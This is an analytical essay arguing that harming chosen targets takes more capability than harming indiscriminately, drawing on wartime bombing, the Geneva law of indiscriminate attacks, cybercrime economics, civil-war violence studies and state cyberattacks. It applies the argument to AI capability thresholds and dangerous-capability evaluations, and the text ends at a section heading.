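# Indiscriminate and discriminating harm: how much capability each requires, and what AI danger thresholds measure

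## What the claim says and what it does not say

It is harder for an attacker to harm only particular people or things than to harm indiscriminately. People who study war have long worked with some version of this claim. It now matters for AI safety too, because AI companies set the level of capability at which they will treat a model as dangerous, then test their models against it. Whether that level is sensible depends partly on which kind of attacker the company had in mind.

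British bombing in the Second World War is an example. The Royal Air Force (RAF) lost as many as half of the bombers it sent on early daylight raids, so it switched to flying at night, when German defences did much less damage but crews could see much less. In the summer of 1941, on the orders of an aide to Churchill, David Bensusan Butt studied photographs from that June and July to find out how close crews were getting to their targets. *Aerial Bombardment and Hitting the Broad Side of a Barn*, published by War on the Rocks, reports that only one in three of the aircraft that had supposedly attacked their target came within five miles of it, and only one in ten over the industrial Ruhr. The RAF set about improving its navigation. It also gave up "precision" raids and targeted whole cities, which a crew might find even when it could not find a particular factory.

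Bombing whole towns was easier than hitting particular buildings, but it still required a large force. In September 1941, RAF planners estimated that they would need 4,000 bombers to destroy 43 German towns. The aircraft would still have to be built, fuelled and crewed.

### Two kinds of harm, three tasks

Harm is discriminating if it reaches chosen targets and spares others, and indiscriminate if whoever causes it does not or cannot control whom it hits.

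"Discriminating" is not a term of praise here, since an atrocity can be discriminating. In 1953 Mau Mau rebels, who were fighting British rule in Kenya, attacked the village of Lari, killing 74 men and wounding 50. Contemporaries widely called the massacre indiscriminate. Kalyvas (2006), in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, reports that the historian David Anderson later found that the attackers had singled out the homesteads of chiefs, headmen and militia leaders and left the neighbours alone, which makes the massacre a case of discriminating harm.

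To harm chosen targets and nobody else, an attacker has to do three things:

- identify the target, which means knowing who or what it is and telling it apart from everything that resembles it;
- reach it, which means bringing the harm to that person or place;
- confine the effects, so that the harm stops there.

Kalyvas gives a similar list for civil wars, where an army must identify, locate and "neutralize" its enemies one by one. The targeting requirement is the extra capability needed for the three tasks.

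An attacker can manage two of the tasks and fail at the other. Butt's crews knew what they were looking for but could not get to it. *Indiscriminate Attacks and the Past, Present, and Future* (Townley, 2017), a law review article by a former legal adviser at the US mission to the United Nations, describes a hypothetical case of the opposite failure. Forces with precision-guided weapons hit exactly the building they aimed at, but they had not properly checked their information, and the building turns out to be civilian. Biological weapons are the standard example of trouble with the third task, because a commander might direct them at soldiers but cannot then control their effects.

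Targeting also comes in degrees. An attacker may target one official, a garrison, everyone of a certain religion, or a city, and the wider the target, the less work it takes to identify it and confine the harm to it. This causes some confusion between disciplines. *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* (Kalyvas 2004) defines indiscriminate violence as violence that selects its victims by their membership in a group, whatever they have individually done. In October 1941 German troops burned two villages in northern Greece and shot all 207 of their male inhabitants in reprisal for attacks by partisans. By Kalyvas's definition that was indiscriminate, because the troops did not ask which men had helped the partisans, even though they had chosen which villages to attack and chosen to shoot the men. So when a political scientist finds that indiscriminate violence takes fewer resources than selective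 violence, the comparison is usually between punishing a group and finding the guilty individuals. That is good evidence that narrow targeting takes more resources than broad targeting, but weaker evidence about harm that falls on people at random.

### The definition in law

The best-known definition of an indiscriminate attack is a legal one. It stands in Article 51(4) of a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes. The article prohibits three kinds of attack:

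- (a) attacks "not directed at a specific military objective";
- (b) attacks with a method or means of combat that "cannot be directed at a specific military ...";
- (c) attacks with a method or means of combat whose effects "cannot be limited as required by this Protocol".

In each case the attack must also, as a result, be of a nature to strike military objectives and civilians without distinction.

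Firing an artillery shell blindly falls under (a). Townley gives bombs carried by balloon as an example of (b) and biological weapons as an example of (c). The delegates adopted Article 51 by 77 votes to one, with 16 abstentions. France voted against it, objecting that the complexity of paragraph 4 would hamper a country defending itself against invasion. According to the ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*, part of its study of customary law, the same three-part definition now binds all parties in both international and civil wars, and states that never joined the Protocol use it too.

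The three kinds line up fairly well with the three tasks. A weapon that falls under (b) cannot be aimed at a chosen target, and the effects of one that falls under (c) cannot be confined. Blind fire is different because the gunner may have been able to aim. The United Nations commission of inquiry on Syria complained that Bashar al-Assad's government forces kept dropping unguided munitions on populated areas even though they had shown that they could carry out precise attacks based on good information. An indiscriminate attack therefore does not prove that the attacker lacked the skill for a discriminating one.

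Article 57 of the Protocol makes these tasks legal duties. Whoever plans an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian losses down, and call the attack off if those losses look excessive. What is feasible depends on an army's capabilities, and more is expected as technology improves. Townley quotes a commentary on the law of air and missile warfare, according to which the meaning of "cannot be directed" may change as precise weapons become common.

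A deliberate attack on civilians is a separate offence. Article 51(2) forbids making the civilian population or individual civilians the object of attack, and also forbids violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among them. Because such an attack is aimed, it can discriminate perfectly and still break the rule, as when an assassin kills one civilian politician in a crowd and harms nobody else.

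How the law classifies an attack depends on what the attacker was aiming at, whereas the capability needed for targeting depends on how narrow the target was. The RAF's campaign against German morale was aimed at civilians, so a lawyer applying today's rules might well call it a deliberate attack on civilians rather than an indiscriminate one. But almost any civilians in the city would do, so targeting them required little capability. The assassin commits the same type of offence and needs much more capability to target one particular person.

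Disproportionate attacks also need to be treated separately. Under Article 51(5), an attack counts as indiscriminate if the attacker should expect civilian losses that are "excessive" relative to the military advantage. Such an attacker may have chosen a lawful target and hit it accurately, knowing that civilians would also be harmed. That is a failure of judgement or conscience, and it need not involve any failure to aim. Townley points out that the ICRC's study of customary law puts disproportionate attacks under a separate rule.

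### Severity is a different scale

Outside the law, people use "indiscriminate" more loosely. Townley counted 17 states that mentioned indiscriminate attacks among the 71 that spoke in a Security Council debate in January 2016. He finds that in public debate the term often means little more than that an attack killed many civilians. This usage conflates severity, which is the total harm in deaths, injuries or money, with discrimination, which concerns who suffers the harm and varies independently of severity.

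A man who punches his neighbour identifies him, reaches him and confines the damage to him, all without any special capability. In 1944 and 1945, German crews could aim their V-weapons, which were flying bombs and rockets, at a metropolis but not at anything in particular inside it. *Air War and the Law of War* (Parks, 1990) reproduces figures showing that flying bombs killed 6,184 civilians in Britain and rockets killed 2,754, while ordinary bombing killed 51,509. The rockets were about as indiscriminate as a weapon can be, yet it took a large industrial state to build them.

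The claim makes sense only when severity is held fixed. It concerns whether inflicting a given amount of harm on chosen targets alone takes more capability than inflicting it on whoever is there. The two cases above appear to contradict the claim, since the discriminating harm took only a fist and the indiscriminate harm took a rocket programme. But the comparison is unfair because the first case involves a bruise and the second involves thousands of deaths.

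Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes a similar distinction in the 2026 guide *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. Musheno pictures a harmful outcome as a gate and an actor's resources as a ladder. The gate's height represents how hard the outcome is for that actor to bring about, not how bad it would be.

### A weak version and a strong version

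Let D(s) be the minimum capability an actor needs to cause harm of severity s to chosen targets while sparing everyone else. Let N(s) be the minimum capability an actor needs to cause harm of the same severity with no restriction on who suffers it. The difference, D(s) − N(s), is the extra capability that targeting requires at that severity.

The weak version of the claim is that removing the need to discriminate never raises the capability required, so N(s) ≤ D(s) at every severity s. This is nearly a matter of logic, since anyone who can meet the stricter requirement can also meet the looser one.

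The strong version holds that dropping the need to discriminate greatly lowers the required capability, so that N(s) is far below D(s). Logic alone cannot settle whether this is true, because it depends on how hard the three tasks are in a given field. It could be true for some kinds of attack but not others, or for ten victims but not ten thousand. The strong version therefore does not follow from the weak one and needs evidence of its own.

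Treating capability as a single number is a simplification. Musheno's CSIS guide lists expertise, money, infrastructure, materials, access, personnel and several other components, and an actor may have plenty of one and little of another. The weak version of the claim still holds, because removing a requirement cannot increase the need for any component. The strong version holds less evenly across components, since an attacker who no longer has to discriminate may need far less intelligence-gathering but the same materials.

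Neither version implies that indiscriminate harm is easy. If N(s) is very high, as it was for the rockets, almost nobody can cause either kind of harm, however large the gap between the two requirements. The two versions also don't predict which kind attackers will choose, because attackers sometimes accept the extra difficulty of targeting to get the results they want. Kalyvas argues that indiscriminate violence in civil wars, though it takes far fewer resources, often works against the side that uses it, and that most armed groups eventually turn to selective violence.

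### Uplift, thresholds and evaluations

Three terms from AI safety connect all this to the measurement of AI danger.

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with other tools, such as a search engine. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats an assisted person's capability as a function of the person's own capability, the AI's capability, and whatever outside access the two have. The paper does not calibrate this function or assume that AI assistance always improves performance. If the strong version holds, a modest improvement could carry a person past N(s) and still leave them far short of D(s). A model might also help mainly with targeting tasks, such as recognising faces or sifting records. That would matter most to attackers who already had the means to do harm but lacked the means to direct it.

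A capability threshold is a written level of AI ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which defines it as "a prespecified level of AI capability" that signals a meaningful rise in risk under the existing safeguards and a need to upgrade them. A developer sets any such level with some attack in mind. If it chooses the level that a discriminating attack requires, and the strong version of the claim is true, the better safeguards will arrive after models are already capable enough to enable equally severe indiscriminate harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes to base misuse thresholds on expected harm, roughly the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, and to separate the harm that would happen without AI from the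 harm that AI adds. This measure allows a fair comparison by putting both kinds of attack on one scale of severity, but it also depends on how often people would attempt each kind, which the claim about capability does not cover.

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something seriously harmful. Definitions of a dangerous capability tend to concern the amount of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a structured survey of 272 experts, defines dangerous capabilities as those that increase an AI system's potential to cause "mass harm" through weapons development, cyber-offence, manipulation and other routes. This definition does not require the harm to fall on a particular target. However, a test has to set a concrete task, which may include a specific and well-defended target. A model may fail such a test only at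 the targeting, in which case the failure is poor evidence that the model could not help someone who does not need to hit a particular target.

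## Why choosing targets costs more

The weak version of the claim is that dropping the need to discriminate never raises the capability required. An attacker who doesn't care who is harmed can use any act that causes harm of severity s, while an attacker who must discriminate can use only the acts that harm nobody but the chosen targets. N(s) is the least capability required by any act in the full set, and D(s) is the least required by any act in the smaller set. Every act in the smaller set is also in the full set, so N(s) ≤ D(s).

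This argument relies on no facts about weapons, computers or people, so it holds everywhere, but it doesn't establish how large the gap D(s) − N(s) is. The gap is zero whenever the least demanding way to cause the harm also discriminates. The man who punches his neighbour is an example, since a punch is about the easiest way to bruise anybody and it bruises only one person. The gap also shrinks as the choice of targets widens, and it disappears once the chosen targets are everyone the attacker can reach. At the other extreme, no amount of capability would let an attacker cause a thousand deaths by harming one official and sparing everyone else.

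Most cases lie somewhere between, and we can expect a gap in them because some targets are harder to harm than others. An attacker who will accept any victim needs only enough capability to harm the easiest target, whereas an attacker with a particular person in mind needs enough to harm that person, who may have guards. The size of the gap depends on how much the targets differ in difficulty and where the chosen one falls among them.

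### Paying for each victim

The most developed theory of the gap comes from the economics of internet crime, where researchers can count both costs and harm in dollars. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, tries to explain why most computer users never experience most attacks. He compares two attackers, Carl and Klara. Carl mounts scalable attacks, whose cost hardly rises with the number of victims, while Klara spends effort on each person she attacks.

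Let k be the number of people attacked and C(k) the cost of attacking them. For Klara, twice as many people cost twice as much, so C(2k) = 2C(k). For Carl they cost less than twice as much, so C(2k) < 2C(k). The reward has the same form for both:

R(k) = k × Y × V

Here Y is the yield, the share of attacked people who succumb, and V is the average amount the attacker extracts from each victim. Doubling k doubles the reward for either attacker. It also doubles Klara's cost but less than doubles Carl's, so her profit exactly doubles and his more than doubles. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010) quotes Herley telling a workshop that someone in Carl's position should "attack everyone as often as possible".

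One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and brought in about $2,800. If it only broke even, each dollar paid for 125,000 emails. If Klara spends an hour of minimum-wage work on each person, the same $2,800 pays for attacks on 386 people. Carl, who sends the spam, reaches about 900,000 times as many.

To take as much money as Carl, Klara has to make up that factor through a better yield, richer victims or both:

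(Klara's Y ÷ Carl's Y) × (Klara's V ÷ Carl's V) ≥ Carl's k ÷ Klara's k

An attacker takes roughly what the victims lose, so making Klara take as much as Carl also keeps the severity of the harm roughly equal, which a fair comparison requires.

Whether Klara can do it depends on Carl's yield. Herley cites an experiment with phishing emails, which trick people by posing as messages from someone they trust. Generic emails succeeded 16% of the time and personalised ones 72%, or 4.5 times as often. If that were Klara's whole advantage in yield, her average victim would have to be worth about 200,000 times as much as Carl's. But spam yields can be far lower. Herley also quotes a figure of 8 sales per 100 million emails for pharmaceutical spam. At that rate, 350 million emails produce 28 sales of $100 each, and Klara could match them by getting $100 from 28 of her 386 people, or about 7%. That is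 hard but not absurd, and Herley concedes that such low yields give her a chance.

He thinks Klara's opportunity disappears over time. Mass attacks increase the supply of stolen passwords and hijacked computers on criminal markets, so prices fall. Carl can make up for this by attacking more people, but Klara can't, because each additional victim takes her as much effort as the last. She has to target unusually valuable victims instead, which works only if a few people hold most of the value and she can tell from outside who they are. Wealth in the United States meets the first condition, since only 1.8% of people are richer than average. If everyone is worth the same, or she can't tell who is worth more, Klara can do no better than attack indiscriminately.

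Carl might also personalise his emails a little. With a 4.5-fold improvement in yield, personalising would pay only if it added less than two or three thousandths of a cent to the cost of each email. That seemed to rule it out in 2010, but Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade (2026) remark in *Attack Once, Compromise All?* that this may no longer hold now that AI can do the personalising.

This supports the strong version well where a scalable attack exists, but often none does. Herley's later article *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* points out that most types of attack are not scalable. If any step requires the attacker to be physically close to the victim, know something about the victim or persuade the victim manually, costs rise with every victim. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Florêncio and Herley, notes that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account,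 but learning a million dogs' names would cost far more than the information is worth. An attacker using such a method has to do extra work for each victim even when any victim will do, so not having to choose saves much less.

The model also covers only part of what targeting involves. Klara has to identify her victims and reach them, but she has little need to confine the effects, because an email to the wrong person does little damage. And she targets people only because it pays. A stalker or a spy who wants a particular person's files can't switch to Carl's method when targeting isn't worth the effort.

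### Choosing victims as a sorting problem

In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Herley answers the title's question by treating the choice of victims as a classification problem, like a doctor's decision about whom to operate on.

A person is viable if attacking that person would yield a profit. Let d be the share of the population that is viable, G the net gain from attacking a viable person, and C the cost of an attack that yields nothing. The attacker can't see who is viable. What the attacker can see is a set of clues, such as a person's job or neighbourhood, which add up to a score. The attacker picks a cut-off and attacks everyone who scores above it. This produces errors in both directions, because some people above the cut-off are not viable and some viable people fall below it. If t is the share of viable people the attacker goes after, and f the share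 of non-viable people, the expected profit per head of population is

d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C

Attacking everybody (t = 1 and f = 1) makes money only if d is greater than C ÷ (G + C). If 1% of people are viable, a success must bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs. If attacks are free, the condition always holds and the attacker has no reason to choose targets.

Suppose that 100 people in a city of a million would fall for a certain fraud, and the fraudster can screen the population with a method that identifies 90% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. The screening finds 90 viable targets and wrongly flags about 10,000 other people, or about 111 for every viable target. To break even, the fraudster therefore has to gain about 111 times as much from each success as he loses on each failure. Without screening, he would have to gain 9,999 times as much.

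That imaginary screening method is very good. By comparison, mammograms catch about 94% of cancers with a false-alarm rate of about 6.5%, according to the *Scale* article, and Herley adds that doctors have had decades of work and millions of examples to learn from. A fraudster who could make only 20 approaches per success would need to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to below 0.2% without missing any more viable targets.

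The same arithmetic applies to an attacker who has 100 enemies in the city and can recognise them only by imperfect signs. Acting on every alarm would harm 90 enemies and 10,000 strangers. For even half of the people harmed to be enemies, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000. An attacker willing to harm anyone has no false alarms, because everyone counts as a hit. In Herley's terms, d rises from one in ten thousand to one. This is the clearest reason to expect a wide gap between the capabilities the two attackers need. The second attacker avoids the sorting problem entirely, provided that the harm works on whoever it reaches. Fraud doesn't work on most people, so even a fraudster who doesn't care who pays must either find the gullible or contact everybody.

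Rare targets are disproportionately hard to find. In one of Herley's examples, an attacker shown one viable and one non-viable person can tell which is which 90% of the time, and a success gains nine times what a failure costs. When one person in ten is viable, the most profitable policy is to go after 82% of the viable people. When one in a hundred is viable, that share falls to 34%, because pursuing more of them would lose more money on failures than it gained from successes. The tenfold drop in viable people therefore cuts the number of victims about 24-fold. Herley finds that at much lower densities, a further tenfold drop can cut the number of victims a thousandfold.

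Better screening would help, but Herley estimates that an attacker might need hundreds of known victims to develop a method that is right 99% of the time. When victims are rare, the attacker can't find that many without already having the method. Attackers can also run out of money, even if the scheme would be profitable in the long run. If each attempt costs $20 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, an attacker with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of spending it all without finding a victim.

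The scammers in Herley's title get round this by having the victims do the sorting. Of the scam emails collected on one website, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named some other West African country. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but corresponding with the people who answer takes a lot of work. Nigeria is so well known for this fraud that mentioning it puts off nearly everyone who would later have seen through a better story, so the people who reply are mostly the ones who will pay. This targeting takes the scammer very little effort, but it works only because gullible people reveal themselves by replying. An attacker looking for particular enemies can't usually count on anything similar.

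Herley's numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured the target densities and error rates that real criminals face. He also assumes that criminals want only profit and run no serious risk of arrest. The sorting problem does not depend on those assumptions, since it arises whenever targets are rare and the signs used to identify them are unreliable.

### One chosen target or any of a thousand

An attacker who knows exactly who the target is still has to succeed against that target. If each attempt works 1% of the time, an attacker who makes one attempt on one chosen target has a 99% chance of failing. An equally skilled attacker who will accept any target can make 1,000 independent attempts on different targets, with about ten expected successes and only about a one-in-23,000 chance of getting none. That attacker would need only 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

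The chosen target still has a 1% chance of being among the ten that fall. But if the first attacker could also make 1,000 independent attempts on that target alone, success would be almost certain there too. How much it matters that the target is fixed therefore depends on whether repeated attempts on it are independent.

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) considers worms and networks of hijacked computers, which can make huge numbers of attempts. Because they repeat the same technique, their attempts on a given target typically all fail or all succeed, so a defence that stops the first attempt will usually stop the rest.

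The 1% figure can describe two different situations. In one, a technique always works on 1% of targets and never works on the rest. An attacker who tries it on 1,000 targets picked at random will get about ten. An attacker who wants one particular target will probably find that it is among the 99%, where repeated attempts won't help. In the other situation, all 1,000 targets run the same software, which has a 1% chance of containing the flaw that the attack needs. The average number of successes is still ten, but the attacker has a 99% chance of getting no targets and a 1% chance of getting all 1,000. So an attacker who doesn't care which targets are hit can count on getting about ten only if the targets differ from one another.

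Lohn wanted to know what would happen if attempts did become independent, as they might if AI systems could vary each one. The first model in the paper supposes that a target has m layers of defence, that each layer fails with probability p, and that an attempt succeeds only if every layer fails. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is then

1 − (1 − p^m)^k

An attacker who gets past a single weak layer of defence 43% of the time will get past ten such layers only about once in 4,600 tries. Lohn notes that an exposed web service may have few lines of defence, while a company protecting valuable secrets can stack up many. An attacker who will take anything can look for exposed services, but one who wants the company's secrets has to get through all its layers.

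Extra attempts are a poor way to make up the difference. With ten layers of this kind, five attempts have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a breach. If the defender added 16 or 17 layers, five million attempts would have the same chance. Lohn concludes that small increases in the number or quality of defences can offset exponential increases in independent attacks.

Repeated attempts on the same target can also become more likely to succeed, because attackers learn from failure. Another of Lohn's models allows for this by assuming that a layer stays broken once an attacker has broken it, so persistent attackers get further. The defender hopes to detect them before they break every layer. If a target has 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break, and the defender has a 5% chance of detecting each attempt, the chance that any of 100,000 separate attackers gets through every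 layer is less than 5%. Doubling the number of layers, the attempts needed per layer or the chance of detection would reduce that to about one in a hundred million.

Lohn presents the models as simplifications, and they assume that the layers fail independently. One stolen administrator's password might open several layers at once, and 15 layers would then protect only as well as a much smaller number of independent ones. Still, the models show that an attacker with a fixed target is at a disadvantage even with many attempts, because the defender of a known target can keep adding protection. Most of the people and systems that an indiscriminate attacker would accept have nobody adding protection for them.

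### Information in civil wars

In a civil war, the targeting problem is mostly a lack of information. Insurgents generally don't identify themselves as fighters, and they live among civilians. A government that wants to punish only insurgents needs civilians' cooperation to find out who they are.

In *A Logic of Indiscriminate Violence*, a chapter of his 2006 book on civil war, Kalyvas asks why armed groups often use indiscriminate violence even though he thinks it usually backfires. He considers four explanations. Observers may have incomplete data or misread the data they have. Commanders may not realise that the violence is backfiring. Their institutions may leave them little choice. Or armed groups may use indiscriminate violence because it takes far fewer resources than selective violence, in which they pick out individuals for what they believe those people have done. Kalyvas concludes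 that the last explanation is the main one.

From this, Kalyvas predicts that indiscriminate violence should be more common where an armed group has little information and few resources, and where one side is far stronger than the other. In the 2004 article, he adds that when the sides are evenly matched, it should be more common early in a war than late, since most groups eventually switch to selective violence.

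The war in Vietnam shows how much work it can take to gather information for choosing targets. By 1969 the United States had stationed officers in South Vietnam's 261 districts to fill in detailed questionnaires, some of them monthly, about every village and hamlet. The resulting ratings could help a commander decide which hamlets to bomb, but not which of the people in them supported the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. Even with that information, the bombs of the time could not have hit only those supporters. Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, describe bombing that discriminated between communities but could not do so between individuals "even when intelligence was good".

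Indiscriminate violence can be cheaper than selective violence and still be expensive. In Vietnam, air forces took up as much as 47% of the combined American and South Vietnamese military budget in 1969. A government that already owns aircraft may find it easier to bomb a hamlet than to find the insurgents inside it, but someone had to pay for the aircraft. Kalyvas's theory is persuasive for the armed groups it concerns, which already have the means of violence but lack information. It gives no reason to think that someone who lacks both could carry out indiscriminate violence without acquiring the means.

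### Does indiscriminate violence backfire?

Kalyvas argues that indiscriminate violence may drive people to support the side it was meant to weaken. When a government punishes only the people who help the rebels, anyone can stay safer by not helping. When it punishes a whole village, staying out of the rebellion offers no protection, while joining the rebels offers at least some. Even a government that tries to be selective can end up using indiscriminate violence, because civilians are often easier to find and kill than insurgents.

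Indiscriminate violence may also weaken rebels. Villagers may blame them for drawing fire and press them to stop or go elsewhere. Heavy violence can also empty the countryside, which deprives rebels of food, taxes and recruits. Incentives alone don't determine whether the violence helps or hurts the rebels more.

Kalyvas reviewed over a hundred studies and 45 historical cases, by one count, and concluded that indiscriminate violence is usually counterproductive. He acknowledged in the same book that the conclusion "is not based on systematic research". Much of the evidence came from people who had joined a rebellion after suffering state violence, and left out those who suffered the same violence and stayed at home. It also seldom included a comparison with similar places that had escaped the violence.

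*Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall, 2009) makes such a comparison, using Russian shelling in Chechnya from 2000 to 2005. The Russians shelled 73 of the 147 settlements within range of two of their artillery bases at least once, and never shelled the other 74. The case is useful because the choice of village seems to have been close to random. One base, which accounted for 71% of the shelling, followed a doctrine of firing at random times, without evidence that an enemy was there, to disrupt rebel movements. Lyall attributes the other base's shelling mainly to drunkenness and accidents. Village features such as population, poverty and altitude predicted only slightly better than chance which villages the Russians would hit.

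Lyall paired each village shelled in 159 artillery strikes with a similar village that had not been shelled. The pairs matched on eight geographical, social and military characteristics, and on the number of rebel attacks and Russian sweeps in the previous 90 days. He counted rebel attacks in both villages for the 90 days before and after each strike. The average fell from 2.11 attacks to 1.50 in the shelled villages, and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the comparison villages. The fall was 0.51 attacks larger in the shelled villages, a reduction of about 24%. Deadlier strikes did not provoke more retaliation, and attacks did not rise in neighbouring villages, as they would have if the rebels had moved there.

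The shelling killed at least 265 people, and Lyall calls such attacks morally abhorrent. He warns against using a 90-day window to draw conclusions about who wins a war. He could not tell whether a gentler policy would have reduced attacks further, because the Russians did not try one.

These gunners were too drunk to aim but could still do serious harm to a village. Their indiscriminate attack therefore required very little skill at choosing or hitting targets, though it did require a battery of 152-millimetre guns and a supply of shells.

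Kocher and colleagues found the opposite in Vietnam. They combined the American hamlet ratings with pilots' post-flight reports of bombing raids to follow more than 10,000 hamlets from July to December 1969. They counted a hamlet as bombed if a raid fell within two kilometres of its centre. They measured who controlled each hamlet on a five-point scale, from full government control to full insurgent control.

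Of the hamlets that the Viet Cong fully controlled in July, 74% of those bombed in September were still under full control in December, compared with 51% of those not bombed. Of the hamlets under moderate Viet Cong control in July, 39% of the bombed ones had become contested or gone over to the government by December, compared with about half of the unbombed ones.

However, hamlets under full Viet Cong control suffered about ten times as much bombing as hamlets under full government control, so the link between bombing and later Viet Cong control might only reflect where the Viet Cong were already strong. To address this, the researchers held constant how much of the surrounding district each side controlled. They also matched bombed hamlets with similar unbombed ones, much as Lyall had done. Finally, they used a statistical technique called instrumental variables. They predicted the bombing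 in September from control in July and August, then used only the predicted part of the bombing to explain control in December. With every method, they found that bombing was associated with more Viet Cong control.

The instrumental-variable results deserve less weight than the others. They are valid only if earlier control affected control in December solely through the bombing and through control in September. But the September rating is a rough five-point scale that could easily miss something lasting about a hamlet. The estimates are also too large to believe. In one version, bombing moves a hamlet more than nine points on a five-point scale. The matched comparison is more credible, though it can't rule out unrecorded differences between the hamlets. The researchers worry most about the activity of ground troops, for which they had no data.

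A later study, *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2016), reduces that worry. The American military used an algorithm with rounded scores to help target air strikes, so two places with almost identical scores could receive different amounts of bombing only because they fell on opposite sides of a rounding threshold. Comparing such places, Dell and Querubin found that bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity. Their study is closer to an experiment than the 1969 comparisons are, and its result agrees with theirs.

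The Vietnamese and Chechen results may both be correct. Lyall counted attacks, while Kocher and colleagues measured control, and a village may have few rebel attacks either because the rebels have lost or because they control it so firmly that they have no need to attack. Kocher and colleagues also suggest that Chechen rebels may have been easier for their neighbours to pressure because they organised village by village. The Viet Cong had a party hierarchy and outside support, so frightened villagers had little hope of persuading them to leave. The violence differed too. The shelling in Chechnya was random, so villagers could not learn from it how to avoid the next strike, whereas the bombing in Vietnam fell mainly on places that the insurgents already held.

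The amount of violence may matter as well. Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace* describes research by Zhukov, who studied Chechnya month by month from 2000 to 2012 and then checked the findings against data on 71 other countries. According to this research, a government does worst when it uses enough repression to anger people but too little to disable the rebels. The study covers government violence in general, so it can't show whether choosing victims more carefully would have changed the result.

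The evidence from Vietnam is stronger now than when Kalyvas wrote, and it supports him. Lyall's study is a well-designed exception, but it covers a short period. Taken together, the evidence suggests that indiscriminate violence often backfires, but not always.

These studies measure whether an attack brought the attacker closer to controlling a population, not how much capability the attack took. The prospect of control affects who will make the effort to choose targets. An army that hopes to govern a village next year has a reason to find out who its enemies there are, but that reason does not apply to an attacker who wants nothing from the victims and will never need their cooperation.

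## Cyberattacks: confined and unconfined damage

Attackers can copy a program almost for free, so how far the damage spreads depends heavily on whether they choose to limit it. That makes cyberattacks a useful test of the strong version of the claim. Four attacks have enough public evidence to compare. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, damaged equipment at one Iranian nuclear site. WannaCry and NotPetya disabled computers around the world in 2017. The SolarWinds operation, discovered in 2020, exposed thousands of organisations, but the intruders followed up on only about a hundred. Governments or journalists have attributed all four to states.

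### Attacks with confined damage

The Stuxnet program damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Natanz in Iran, and spread far beyond that site. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), from the security company Symantec, reports about 100,000 infected computers by September 2010, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. But the destructive part of the program ran only on equipment arranged as it was at Natanz. The oil company Chevron found Stuxnet on its own network and reported no harm.

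Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010. It has not published its own count. Albright, Brannan and Walrond thought Stuxnet was a plausible cause (*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, 2010). Barzashka argues that the attack did not set back the enrichment programme (*Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, 2013).

Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted responsibility. David Sanger reported in the *New York Times* in 2012 that the two countries carried out the attack together, as part of an operation that began in 2006. According to Sanger, they spent months learning how the plant operated, then tested the program on centrifuges of the same type that Libya had surrendered. They had not meant it to leave Natanz. Symantec estimated that writing the program took five to ten core developers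 about six months, not counting managers and testers. The intelligence work would be additional.

Some of the effort behind Stuxnet clearly went into sparing others. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, told *Smithsonian* magazine that the program looked as if Washington lawyers had been involved. But its developers would have needed detailed knowledge of centrifuges even if they hadn't cared whose they broke. They also wanted the Iranians to mistake the damage for ordinary breakdowns. Ralph Langner, a German engineer who analysed the program, judged in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that more than half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. Stuxnet is therefore good evidence that secret, precise, physical damage takes a great deal of capability, but the public record doesn't show how much of that capability the developers needed only for discrimination.

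In the SolarWinds operation, the intruders chose their victims after the compromised software had been distributed. SolarWinds, which sells software for managing computer networks, told US regulators in December 2020 that intruders had compromised one of its products and that as many as 18,000 customers might have installed the affected version. Anne Neuberger, who led the White House response, said in February 2021 that the intruders had then compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. That is about one in 165 of the 18,000 customers potentially exposed.

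In April 2021 the US government attributed the operation to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, and said the SVR could have spied on or disrupted more than 16,000 computer systems. The SVR therefore seems to have had the means of mass disruption before it did the extra work of stealing secrets from particular victims. That order fits the claim that discrimination takes more capability, but the size of the gap depends on how the extra work compared with the work of getting access, which nobody outside the SVR knows. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, guessed that more than 1,000 engineers had worked on the operation, but Microsoft was a victim and had a reason to stress the attackers' strength.

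The SVR may also have limited its intrusions to stay hidden, since each further one risked exposing the whole operation. The security company FireEye eventually uncovered the operation while investigating a breach of its own network.

The damage was less confined than the spying, because customers that the SVR had ignored still had to pay to find out whether they had been spied on. BitSight and Kovrr, two companies that assess cyber risk, estimated insured losses at $90 million. That figure excludes the value of the stolen secrets, which is hard to express in money.

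### Attacks with unconfined damage

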